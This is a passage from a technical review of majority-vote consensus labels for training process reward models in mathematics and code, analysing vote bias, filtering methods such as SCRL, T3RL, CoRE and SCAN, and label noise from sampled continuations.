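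How the wrong answers are distributed can therefore matter as much as how often the model is right. At *q* = 0.7, the correct answer, 42, has a probability of 0.35 and loses to 36, which has 0.65. Now suppose that half of the wrong solutions count 8 days instead of 6 and end in 48. Then 42 still has 0.35, but 36 and 48 have 0.325 each, so a large vote picks 42. The difference is much smaller in a vote of 3, which picks 42 with probability 0.28 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, with three-way ties broken at random.

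Such a narrow lead takes many solutions to detect. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), which studies votes among modified copies of a model and among ordinary samples, proves a lower bound. If the most probable answer leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$ and there are *A* possible answers, a vote of *m* solutions finds it with probability at least

$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$$

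With three answers and a margin of 0.025, this bound guarantees 95% only with at least about 11,800 solutions. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 4,000. Both figures are far more than the 8 to 16 solutions that developers typically sample for step labels.

The correct answer is often the most frequent one without reaching a majority. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to each of 500 MATH problems. The most frequent answer was correct for 45% of the problems, but more than half of the solutions reached the correct answer for only 20%. So more than half of the correct consensus answers came from problems that the model got wrong at least half the time. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) also found scattered answers in small models, with an average of 3.8 different answers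 among five solutions for a Qwen model and 3.0 for a Gemma model. Exact inversion is therefore probably less common than readers might expect from the museum example, though a wrong consensus still gives low labels to the best prefixes.

### More votes make the vote more consistent

With more votes, the consensus settles on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for this on problems with two answers. Let *B* be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the probability that a vote of *m* solutions misses the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong consensus is

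$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

*B* is the bias, and *V* comes from the variance of a finite sample. The vote can be wrong when *B* = 0, or right when *B* = 1, only if the sample is unrepresentative. In the museum example, the probability that the consensus is 42 changes with the number of votes as follows:

| Solutions that vote | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
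| 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 101 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

As the number of votes grows, the first column moves towards 1 and the last towards 0. The paper also proves that *V* is at most $e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$, where *p* is the probability that one solution is correct. The variance therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, while the bias stays the same.

As more solutions are sampled per problem, the share of wrong votes across a dataset approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. In Bay and Yearick's MATH data, the accuracy of the vote levelled off at about 64 solutions per problem, and increasing the sample to 256 barely improved it.

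Sampling more continuations per prefix doesn't help either. It makes the estimate of $v(\hat{a})$ more precise, but $v(\hat{a})$ is the wrong quantity to estimate when the consensus answer is wrong. At *q* = 0.7, going from 8 to 800 continuations reduces the standard error of the correct count's label from about 0.12 to about 0.012, but the label stays at 0.125.

To reduce the bias, the votes have to come from a different distribution of answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a model on whichever of its own solutions matched a target answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points when the target was the model's own majority answer, by 4.5 points when it was the consensus of other models, and by 5.5 points when it was the gold answer. According to the paper, sampling the same model again reinforces its systematic errors, which the other models do not all share. The experiment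 used whole solutions, but the consensus of other models could also be the target for step labels.

### One wrong vote affects every solution to the problem

Chance errors from the continuations are largely independent from one prefix to the next, but a wrong vote changes the target answer for every prefix of the problem. With 8 solutions of 8 steps each, one vote sets the target answer for 64 labels.

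If 20% of labels are wrong at random, each problem has about 13 wrong labels out of 64, and a PRM can still learn from the other 51 that a mistaken step is wrong. If the majority vote instead picks the wrong answer on 20% of problems, the other 80% have no label errors from the vote. But in the affected problems, the mistake that leads to the consensus answer gets a high label in every solution that contains it, so the PRM could not learn that the step is wrong by comparing more solutions to the same problem.

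A formula from survey statistics, which Bay and Yearick apply to repeated solutions, gives an idea of the scale. If the errors in *n* labels have an average correlation of $\rho$, then for estimating an average error rate they are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 64 labels of one problem are worth about 2. A developer who wants to know how many labels are wrong should therefore check a few labels on many problems instead of many labels on a few.

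More data of the same kind doesn't remove the errors either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for models trained on preference pairs from majority votes. With two possible answers, and with high probability,

$$R \le \tilde{R} + \alpha + e^{-2m\gamma^2} + G$$

Here *R* is the model's average loss measured against the true preferences, $\tilde{R}$ is its loss on the training labels, and $\alpha$ is the share of problems whose most probable answer is wrong. The third term covers sampling error in the vote, if the probability of the correct answer is always at least $\gamma$ away from one half. More votes reduce the third term and more training pairs reduce the fourth, *G*, but neither reduces $\alpha$. This is an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't prove that a trained model will reproduce all the errors in its labels.

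### A perfect fit reproduces the majority vote

The last step of a solution states the final answer, so the step's label is 1 if that answer matches the consensus and 0 if it does not. A PRM that learned its training labels perfectly would score the step the same way.

Suppose this PRM chooses among several solutions to one of its training problems. Every solution that disagrees with the consensus gets a total of 0, whether the developer multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest. A solution that agrees gets a positive total if each of its steps has a positive label. The exact prefix values are always positive for such a solution, because the solution itself reaches the consensus answer from each of its prefixes. Labels estimated from 8 continuations can occasionally be 0 by chance, which would create ties. Otherwise, the PRM picks the consensus answer, as the original vote did, whenever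 at least one solution contains it. The extra computation for the continuations affects only which of the agreeing solutions it picks.

A PRM that fit gold labels perfectly would be much more valuable, because it would choose a correct solution to a training problem whenever the sample contained one. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, at least one of the 256 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems, and the most frequent answer was correct for 45%. A perfect fit to gold labels on this set of problems would therefore score 88%, compared with 45% for a perfect fit to consensus labels.

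A PRM trained on a fixed set of consensus labels can beat the vote only if it disagrees with some of those labels. It has to apply what it learned from problems with a correct consensus to problems with a wrong one. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study when a model can correct its teacher in this way. In one example, a simple rule labels texts as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A classifier that looks only at individual words can match the rule perfectly by giving weight to those two words, in which case it repeats the rule's mistakes. A classifier built on a language model's representation of the whole text did better than the rule.

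Their explanation is that the better classifier gives similar texts similar labels. If a text with a wrong label resembles many texts with correct ones, the classifier can't fit the wrong label without making errors on the others. The theory assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class.

The same could happen with steps. For example, ten problems might require counting days inclusively, with *q* = 0.4 in seven and *q* = 0.7 in three. With large votes, the consensus is right for the seven and wrong for the three. If the PRM can't tell the problems apart, its best score for each version of the step is the average label over all ten. This is about 0.74 for the correct count and 0.45 for the slip, so the PRM scores the correct count higher even in the three problems where the vote was wrong. If instead four problems had *q* = 0.4 and six had *q* = 0.7, the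 averages would be 0.55 and 0.67. The PRM would then score the slip higher in all ten, and would do worse than voting on the four problems that the vote got right. Generalising helps only if wrong votes on similar steps are uncommon enough.

What a PRM learns about scoring steps from known answers can carry over to new problems. Wang, Li and colleagues used a LLaMA2-70B model to generate 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their Math-Shepherd PRM selected a correct solution for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for majority voting. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage with 8 solutions per problem, so even a PRM trained with correct answers may not beat majority voting.

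A model can also become more accurate than its initial majority vote if the labels change during training. In one *TTRL* experiment on problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition, the trained model's single answers were on average more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the initial model's majority vote. TTRL takes new votes as the model improves, so its targets can improve too, but a PRM trained on data labeled once keeps the targets from the first vote.

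## How often is the consensus wrong, and does the size of the majority reveal it?

In published measurements on small models, the consensus answer was wrong on anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths of the problems. Larger majorities are right more often, so a developer can remove many errors by discarding close votes. But some wrong answers win by a wide margin, and no filter based on vote counts can find them.

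### Measured accuracy of consensus answers

Liao and colleagues tested a plain vote among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The vote was right on 65.0% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, compared with 32.7% for single solutions. On the much harder AIME 2024, voting raised accuracy from 7.7% to 19.2%, so about four in five consensus answers were still wrong.

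*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) examines 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 128 problems from level 4 of MATH, the second hardest of its five levels. Its counts imply that the plain majority vote was wrong on 34 or 35 of the problems, or about 27%.

| Problems | Model | Consensus correct (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 73 | Mehrish and Vascon |
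| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.0 | Liao and colleagues |
| MATH, 500 problems | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45 | Bay and Yearick |
| AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.4 | Liao and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37 | *TTRL* |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2 | Liao and colleagues |

Small differences between rows mean little because the number of votes varies, but the effect of difficulty is clear. These models are all small. Stronger ones would get more of these problems right, but a developer with a stronger model would probably want labels for harder problems.

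For code, Jiao and colleagues measured how many of PFPO's voted tests were valid, meaning that a known correct program produced the voted output on the same input. The share was 62.68% in the first round, 66.80% in the second and 66.75% in the third. When the votes came from GPT-4o's programs instead, 82.41% of the tests were valid.

The team attributes the plateau to repeated training on a fixed set of problems. The percentages mean that a correct program would fail more than a third of the first-round tests on average, which is a good reason for PFPO to accept programs that pass only some of their tests.

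### Vote share as a sign of correctness

The vote share is the fraction of solutions that give the consensus answer. Jiao and colleagues compared it with correctness on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Their model wrote 64 programs per problem, and they calculated the fraction of programs that produced the most common output, averaged over the tests. The voted outputs were reliable when the programs agreed strongly, but the vote share separated right and wrong outputs less well on harder problems. They also plotted consensus accuracy against vote share for mathematics and drew a similar conclusion, but did not recommend a cut-off.

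There are exceptions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a training experiment, they selected 32 problems on which the consensus was wrong even though its vote share was above 40%. A developer who kept every consensus answer above that threshold would have kept all 32 wrong answers, but the paper does not report how common such cases are.

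### Agreement among continuations

Consensus step labels depend on continuations as well as on the vote, so it matters whether agreement among continuations also correlates with correctness. Hammoud and colleagues tested this directly by having models continue their own solutions from several cuts. They used gold answers only afterwards, to check the agreement signal.

The seven models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters: DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B and 14B), EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, Light-R1-7B-DS, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and QwQ-32B. Each model wrote its original solution with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. For the continuations, the team tried both greedy decoding and random sampling. Another language model extracted the final answers, and ties in the vote went to the answer that appeared first.

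The vote matched or beat the original answer in most cases. The table lists the largest gains on each year's problems and the losses the team names.

| Model | Problems | Continuations | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | AIME 2024 | sampled | +13.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | greedy | +10.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | sampled | +10.0 |
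| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | sampled | −3.33 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | AIME 2024 | greedy | −6.66 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.33 points and the largest gain is four problems. Hammoud and colleagues also write that they never saw the vote replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Their own results contradict this, because DeepScaleR's accuracy fell by 6.66 points, so the vote must have overturned at least two correct answers.

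To measure agreement, the team used the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is here the share of the continuations that end in answer *a*. Average entropy was lower on the problems that the model had originally answered correctly.

A developer cannot work out from a difference in averages how many wrong answers have low entropy. The continuations also share much of their text, so a model that reaches an answer early and then rechecks it will probably repeat that answer from most of the later cuts, whether or not it is right. Low entropy is therefore useful evidence about a whole problem, but the experiment did not test whether it can identify a wrong step.

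### SCRL: a minimum share and a margin

The simplest filter keeps a problem only if the consensus is strong enough. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, built such a filter into SCRL, a variant of test-time reinforcement learning. Let $p_1$ be the share of the most frequent answer and $p_2$ the share of the runner-up. SCRL accepts the consensus answer only if

$$p_1 \ge 0.375 \quad\text{and}\quad p_1 - p_2 > 0.125$$

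With 32 solutions, the leading answer needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least 5. If it misses either threshold, no solution to that problem earns a reward for agreeing with it.

The table compares SCRL with TTRL, which always accepts the most frequent answer. Both methods used 32 solutions per vote. Minerva contains physics-based problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

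| Accuracy after training (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| AMC | 39.4 | 41.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Minerva | 31.6 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 | 25.4 |

On average, SCRL gained 1.6 points with the smaller model and 7.7 with the larger one. Most of the 7.7-point gain comes from Minerva, where TTRL became unstable and the table gives TTRL's best score before it broke down. Without Minerva, the larger model's average gain is 2.8 points.

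SCRL combines several changes, so the team also removed them one at a time in tests with Qwen2.5-3B. Removing the filter, which requires a minimum vote share and margin, cut accuracy from 8.4% to 3.9% on AIME 2025, where the votes were weak. On AMC, where the model was already fairly accurate, removing it raised accuracy slightly, from 41.5% to 41.8%.

The filter can also reject too many problems. SCRL did worse than TTRL on Minerva with the smaller model, whose answers were widely scattered. Yan and colleagues explain that few problems passed the filter because correct answers to these problems can differ in numerical precision or form, which splits the correct vote. Converting answers to one format more reliably might have recovered some of these problems.

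These results may overstate what the filter would do for a PRM. In SCRL and TTRL, the training method rescales the rewards within each problem. If a fraction *f* of the solutions gets the reward, the push towards each of them is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This factor is 0.5 when 80% of the solutions agree and 3 when only 10% do, so if the consensus answer is wrong, training reinforces each solution that reached it six times as strongly at 10% agreement as at 80%. The cross-entropy loss for a PRM has no such factor, so weak votes should do less damage in PRM training, and removing them should help less.

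### Negative labels for rare answers

SCRL can still learn from a problem without a clear winner. Yan and colleagues argue that it is easier to recognise a wrong answer than a right one when the votes are scattered. SCRL treats an answer as wrong if it meets two conditions:

- Its share of the votes is below 0.125.
- The model was at least as uncertain, on average, when it wrote the solutions with this answer as when it wrote all its solutions to the problem.

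Uncertainty here means the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over a solution. In Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to AIME 2024 problems, it averaged 0.208 for correct solutions and 0.288 for incorrect ones. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where the averages were 0.245 for correct solutions and 0.272 for incorrect ones. The second condition protects answers that are rare but correct.

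Negative labels mattered more than the positive filter. Without them, accuracy fell from 8.4% to 1.2% on AIME 2025 and from 41.5% to 37.7% on AMC. The team found that the negative labels were almost always right on AMC. A high rate is to be expected, because a problem has at most one correct answer and most rare answers are wrong.

SCRL applies both filters only to whole solutions. A developer labeling steps could use the negative rule to keep part of a problem that fails the vote, for example by labeling prefixes 0 when all their continuations end in rejected answers. But the rule needs a large sample. With 8 solutions, even an answer with a single vote has a share of exactly 0.125, so SCRL would never reject any answer.

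### T3RL: extra votes for solutions that pass a check

Share and margin rules use only the model's own answers. T3RL, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, adds evidence from running code. A second language model, the verifier, turns each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets $\omega$ votes instead of one:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\omega & \text{if solution } i \text{ passes}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

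Suppose seven museum solutions end in 36 and three in 42. With $\omega = 5$, if two of the solutions for 42 pass and no others do, 42 wins by 11 votes to 7. But the solutions for 36 might pass too, because the subtraction 9 − 3 = 6 is correct arithmetic, and a verifier that copied it into Python would get 36. Running code catches calculation errors better than it catches a wrong choice of calculation.

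With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 16 solutions per problem, the weighted vote was right on 20.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 19.2% for the plain vote. It also beat the plain vote by 2.1 points on AMC and 0.5 on MATH-500. Training on the weighted vote made a larger difference on AIME, where T3RL scored 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. T3RL also beat TTRL by 2.0 points on AMC and 1.6 on MATH-500, and it scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

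Much of this model's improvement depended on a separate verifier. When the model checked its own solutions, its AIME score was only 16.7%. A separate verifier made little difference for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 17.1% with one and 16.9% when it checked its own solutions, compared with 13.3% for TTRL.

The verifier judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, and discarding every solution that failed the check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed. T3RL has also been tried only on whole answers. The weighted vote could set the target for step labels without any other change to the algorithm, but it would require one check per full solution.

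### CoRE: similar and confident solutions

In *CoRE*, a smaller group of solutions can beat the majority if its members are more alike and the model was more confident in them. Mehrish and Vascon link every pair of solutions that give the same answer. The link is stronger if the two solutions use similar wording and if the model gave high probability to the words in both. Every solution starts with the same weight. CoRE then repeatedly shifts weight towards solutions with strong links to others that already have high weight, and the answer with the most weight at the end wins.

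Because the starting weights are equal, a large group begins with an advantage. Suppose *n* correct solutions have links of strength *c* among themselves, and a larger group of *m* wrong solutions has links of strength *d*. The correct group wins only if

$$c > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,d$$

With 8 correct and 24 wrong solutions, the correct group's links must be 3.3 times as strong as the wrong group's. Similar wording alone cannot achieve this, because under the paper's settings a link's strength before the confidence adjustment ranges only from 0.55 to 1, a ratio of about 1.8. The rest has to come from higher confidence in the correct solutions. If their average log-probability per token is 0.3 higher than that of the wrong solutions, the required ratio falls from 3.3 to about 1.

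On the 128 level-4 problems, CoRE corrected 10 wrong consensus answers and replaced 4 correct ones with wrong ones, raising accuracy from about 73% to about 78%. In most of the 10 corrections, the winner of the plain vote was empty or endlessly repeated text. Removing unreadable answers before the count would avoid some of these errors without CoRE. In one of the corrected problems, 14 solutions gave an angle as 35° and only 8 gave the correct 75°. That correction needed the full method because neither similarity nor confidence was enough on its own.

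Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, training with CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. But with Qwen3-8B, CoRE scored lower than plain voting on both AIME 2024 (42.8% against 46.7%) and GPQA (37.4% against 42.0%). Mehrish and Vascon tested whole answers and did not produce step labels.

### Thresholds keep shared mistakes

In the museum example, the correct answer gets 57.5% of a large vote when the slip has probability 0.4, and the wrong answer gets 65% when the slip has probability 0.7. A minimum share of 60% would discard the correct consensus and keep the wrong one, while SCRL's rule would accept both.

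Small samples give a similar result. The table shows how often each answer would meet SCRL's minimum share and margin in a vote of 8 solutions.

| Probability of the slip | Accepts 42 (correct) | Accepts 36 (wrong) | Rejects the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 71% | 19% |

In the first row, the consensus is wrong in 29% of the votes that the filter accepts, compared with 34% of plain votes with ties broken at random. In the second row, the filter accepts the wrong answer more often than it accepts the right answer in the first row. Vote counts can reveal when a sample is too close to decide, but not when most of the model's solutions share a mistake.

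Of these filters, only PFPO's works on step scores, and it has the same limitation. When the consensus is 36, the slip scores 7/8 and the correct count scores 1/8, a gap that would pass even the stricter thresholds PFPO used for code.

Thresholds also change the mix of easy and hard problems that remain. Suppose a dataset has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the consensus answer is correct for 90 of the easy problems and 40 of the hard ones. Suppose also that a threshold keeps 90% of the correct answers to easy problems, 30% of the correct answers to hard problems, and 20% of all wrong answers.

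| | Before the filter | Wrong before | After the filter | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 100 | 10 | 83 | 2 |
| Hard problems | 100 | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| All problems | 200 | 70 (35%) | 107 | 14 (13%) |

Filtering lowers the overall error rate from 35% to 13%, but half of the remaining hard problems still have a wrong consensus. Hard problems now make up only 22% of the data, so a developer who checked the labels on a random sample of the filtered problems would mostly see easy ones.

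Training a PRM requires examples of mistakes. If a developer keeps only problems with a vote share above 90%, fewer than one in ten solutions to each problem ends in a different answer. The training data then contains many correct steps and few errors, and most of those errors come from problems that the model usually solves. A lower threshold keeps more informative problems but also admits more wrong majority answers. None of these studies measured which threshold works best for step labels.

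## How much label error comes from the continuations and not from the vote?

Even if a filter removed every wrong consensus answer, many step labels would still be wrong. When the consensus answer is correct, it produces the same step labels as the known (gold) answer. In one comparison, hard labels based on gold answers disagreed with human annotators on more than a third of steps. Several methods reduce this noise, but most rely on the known answer.

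### Repairs, failures and chance

In the museum example, a single continuation that repairs the slip is enough to give the wrong step a hard label of 1. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns that this happens more with models that reflect on and correct their own work.

The opposite error occurs when a sound step gets a 0 because the completer fails afterwards. If the completer finishes an olympiad problem from a sound first step only 5% of the time, all 8 continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

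Soft labels also vary by chance. If the prefix value is 0.5, a label from 8 continuations has a standard error of about 0.18 and a 29% chance of being at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

More continuations reduce this chance variation but have a mixed effect on hard labels. The table gives the probability of a hard label of 1 in the two examples.

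| Continuations | Slip, repaired 1 time in 8 | Sound step, completed 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 88% | 56% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Sampling more continuations corrects the sound step's label but makes the slip's label wrong. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, because with enough continuations the slip gets a higher label (0.125) than the sound step (0.05).

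### How often the labels disagree with human markers

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. It uses seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, with gold answers as targets. The last column shows agreement after correction by a language-model judge, which a later subsection explains.

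| Completer | Agreement with human labels (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 | 66.7 |

The labels from the 32B completer agreed with the human markers less often than those from the 1.5B mathematics models, perhaps because the larger model repairs more mistakes. Xie and colleagues also varied the number of continuations and found large deviations from the human labels at every number they tried.

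*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured noise per solution. It sampled 8 continuations from each step of the ProcessBench solutions and took the first step with no successful continuations as the error. A solution counted as noisy if this location differed from the human experts' annotation. The noise ratio was 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the continuations and 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did. These figures are higher than the step-level error rates partly because one wrong label can make a whole solution noisy.

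A rough calculation compares the label errors from continuations with those from voting. Suppose 33.5% of hard labels are wrong when the target is right, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and suppose a wrong vote reverses every label. Reversal corrects the labels that were already wrong, so 66.5% of labels are wrong on problems where the vote is wrong. If the vote is wrong on 27% of problems, as in Mehrish and Vascon's level-4 data, the overall error rate rises from 33.5% to about 42%. If it is wrong on 63%, as *TTRL* reported for AIME 2024, the rate rises to about 54%. By this estimate, continuations cause most of the label errors on moderately hard problems, and the vote adds more as problems get harder. The inputs come from different problems and models, so only the general pattern is informative.

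### What noisy labels do to training

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset of 565,096 solutions to problems that include images. Each step has 16 continuations and a hard label. Only 3.57% of the steps are labeled 0, and many of the others are labeled 1 because a few of their continuations succeeded by luck.

The team trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. One quarter had the solutions with the lowest average share of successful continuations, and another was chosen to favour solutions with both labels. The two had similar proportions of steps labelled 0 (12.6% and 11.0%), but the second gave the better PRM. Its positive labels were based on more successes, which fits the view that steps with very few successes act like mislabelled errors.

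Li and colleagues also model the effect of noise on the gradient, the adjustment that each example makes to the PRM. Let *q* be the true probability that a step is correct, given what the PRM can see, and let $\eta$ be the probability that noise flips its label. For an ideal PRM, the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

Without noise, this is *q*(1 − *q*), so uncertain steps have the most influence. Noise shrinks this term and adds a constant that doesn't depend on the step. At $\eta = 0.25$ the *q*(1 − *q*) term disappears, and every step has the same influence on average. The formula assumes independent flips, so it may describe chance errors but not the errors from a wrong vote.

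The team's selection rule favours solutions with mixed labels and well-supported positive steps. Training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, matched training on the full dataset. The rule needs only the success shares, so a developer could apply it to consensus labels. But it would not detect a wrong consensus, because the slip that leads to 36 has 7 successes in 8 and so looks well supported.

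### SCAN: self-confidence and softer labels near the error

Ding and colleagues' SCAN cleans the labels using self-confidence rather than a stronger model. Self-confidence is the share *s* of a model's full solutions to a problem that reach the gold answer. When *s* was low, the completer often failed after sound steps, so the labels placed the error too early. The Qwen completer often repaired mistakes when *s* was high, which made the labels place the error too late. For Llama, these late placements were spread more evenly across values of *s*. Problems with high self-confidence had less label noise overall.

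SCAN works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and the program computes *s*.
2. If *s* is high, solutions with the correct answer enter the training data with every step marked correct. They need no continuations.
3. If *s* is above a threshold, the model also writes 8 continuations from each step of the wrong solutions, stopping at the first step with no successes.
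4. The steps before this point get the label 1, except for the last two, which get a soft label adjusted for self-confidence.

With $c_t$ for the share of successful continuations, the adjusted label is

$$y_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{s},\,1\right)$$

The last two steps are treated differently because the true error often lies just before the detected one. Dividing by *s* adjusts for the completer's weakness, since a model that rarely solves the problem will often fail even from a correct prefix.

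In the museum example with *q* = 0.4, *s* is 0.575. Suppose a solution makes the slip in step 2 and multiplies 6 × 6 = 36 in step 3. One in 8 continuations succeeds after step 2 and none after step 3, so SCAN detects the error at step 3, one step late. But it gives step 2 a label of 0.125/0.575, or about 0.22, where the hard label was 1. Step 1, after which a share of about 0.575 of continuations succeeds, still gets about 1.

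SCAN made a large difference on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5B model reached an F1 score of 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 reached with human labels. With 197,000 solutions from three models, the score rose to 59.1. SCAN also cut the noise ratio from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen. Some of that reduction probably comes from leaving out problems that the model rarely solves.

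The method also takes relatively little compute. All 197,000 solutions took 374.5 GPU hours, while *Beyond the First Error* reports about 23,040 GPU hours for 8 continuations from each of about a million steps. The hardware and datasets differ, but SCAN clearly saves work by skipping solutions with correct answers. As a result, those with flawed steps enter the data as fully correct. Ding and colleagues list such false positives as a limitation.

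With a consensus answer, self-confidence becomes the vote share, so it no longer shows whether the model is good at a problem or only consistent. At *q* = 0.7, the gold answer would give *s* = 0.35, but the consensus answer, 36, gives 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the problem with the gold answer and accept it with the consensus answer. SCAN would then give the correct count a label of 0.125/0.65, or about 0.19. The adjustment near the error still works when the vote is right, so SCAN is useful only on problems where the developer trusts the vote.

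### Checking for repairs and replacing doubtful labels

Xie and colleagues handle repairs and failures separately. To find repairs, they use a language model to check whether a later step in each successful continuation corrects the step under review. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the museum example, the one continuation that corrected the slip would count as a failure, and the hard label would fall from 1 to 0.

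This check raised agreement with human labels for every completer in the table above, but even after it about three labels in ten were wrong. A failed continuation gives the judge nothing comparable to look for, since it does not show whether the mistake came before or after the step. The second part of the method therefore changes labels during training. The team trains a PRM, compares its score $r_t$ for each step with the label $y_t$, and replaces the label if the two differ by more than a threshold $\delta$:

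$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then train again on the new labels. Over three rounds, $\delta$ falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

All three PRMs in the main experiment used the same 128,000 solutions, about a million steps. The ProcessBench F1 score was 30.4 with the original hard labels, 44.3 after the check for repairs and 57.4 after the replacement rounds. In one test solution, a step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The first PRM scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one scored it 35.8. In another solution, a correct conversion from base three scored 40.3 with the first PRM and 89.1 with the final one.

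The gains in choosing solutions were smaller. In best-of-8 selection on solutions from four models, the final PRM's scores ranged from 0.9 points below majority voting to 1.4 points above it.

**With a consensus answer**, the judge can still detect when a continuation revises an earlier step, but if the consensus is wrong, this check can make the labels less accurate. Suppose the consensus answer is 36, and a continuation starts from the correct count of 7 days, changes it to 6 and ends in 36. The judge would discount this success, so the soft label of the correct count would fall from 1/8 to 0. The incorrect count of 6 would keep its soft label of 7/8 unless the judge detected the mistake without help from the continuation.

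The replacement rule works without an answer as long as the labels are mostly right. Of the ten counting problems from earlier, seven have a correct consensus and three have a wrong one. The PRM scores the correct count about 0.74 and the slip about 0.45. With $\delta = 0.3$, the rule raises the label of the correct count from 0.125 to 0.74 in the three problems with a wrong consensus and lowers the label of the slip from 0.875 to 0.45. In the other seven, it raises the label of the slip from 0.125 to 0.45, which makes that label less accurate, but the correct count still ranks above the slip.

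If six of the ten votes are wrong, the PRM scores the correct count 0.55 and the slip 0.67. The rule then replaces good labels in the other four problems with these scores, so the slip ranks higher there too. Replacement can repair some voting errors, but it spreads them when most votes on similar steps are wrong.

### FreePRM: a buffer between right and wrong

*FreePRM* uses no continuations, so it avoids the noise they add. It labels every step of a solution by whether the solution reaches the gold answer, as Xu and colleagues do in *Full-Step-DPO*, so its "pseudo-labels" require known answers. These labels are also noisy, because a wrong solution usually begins with some correct steps.

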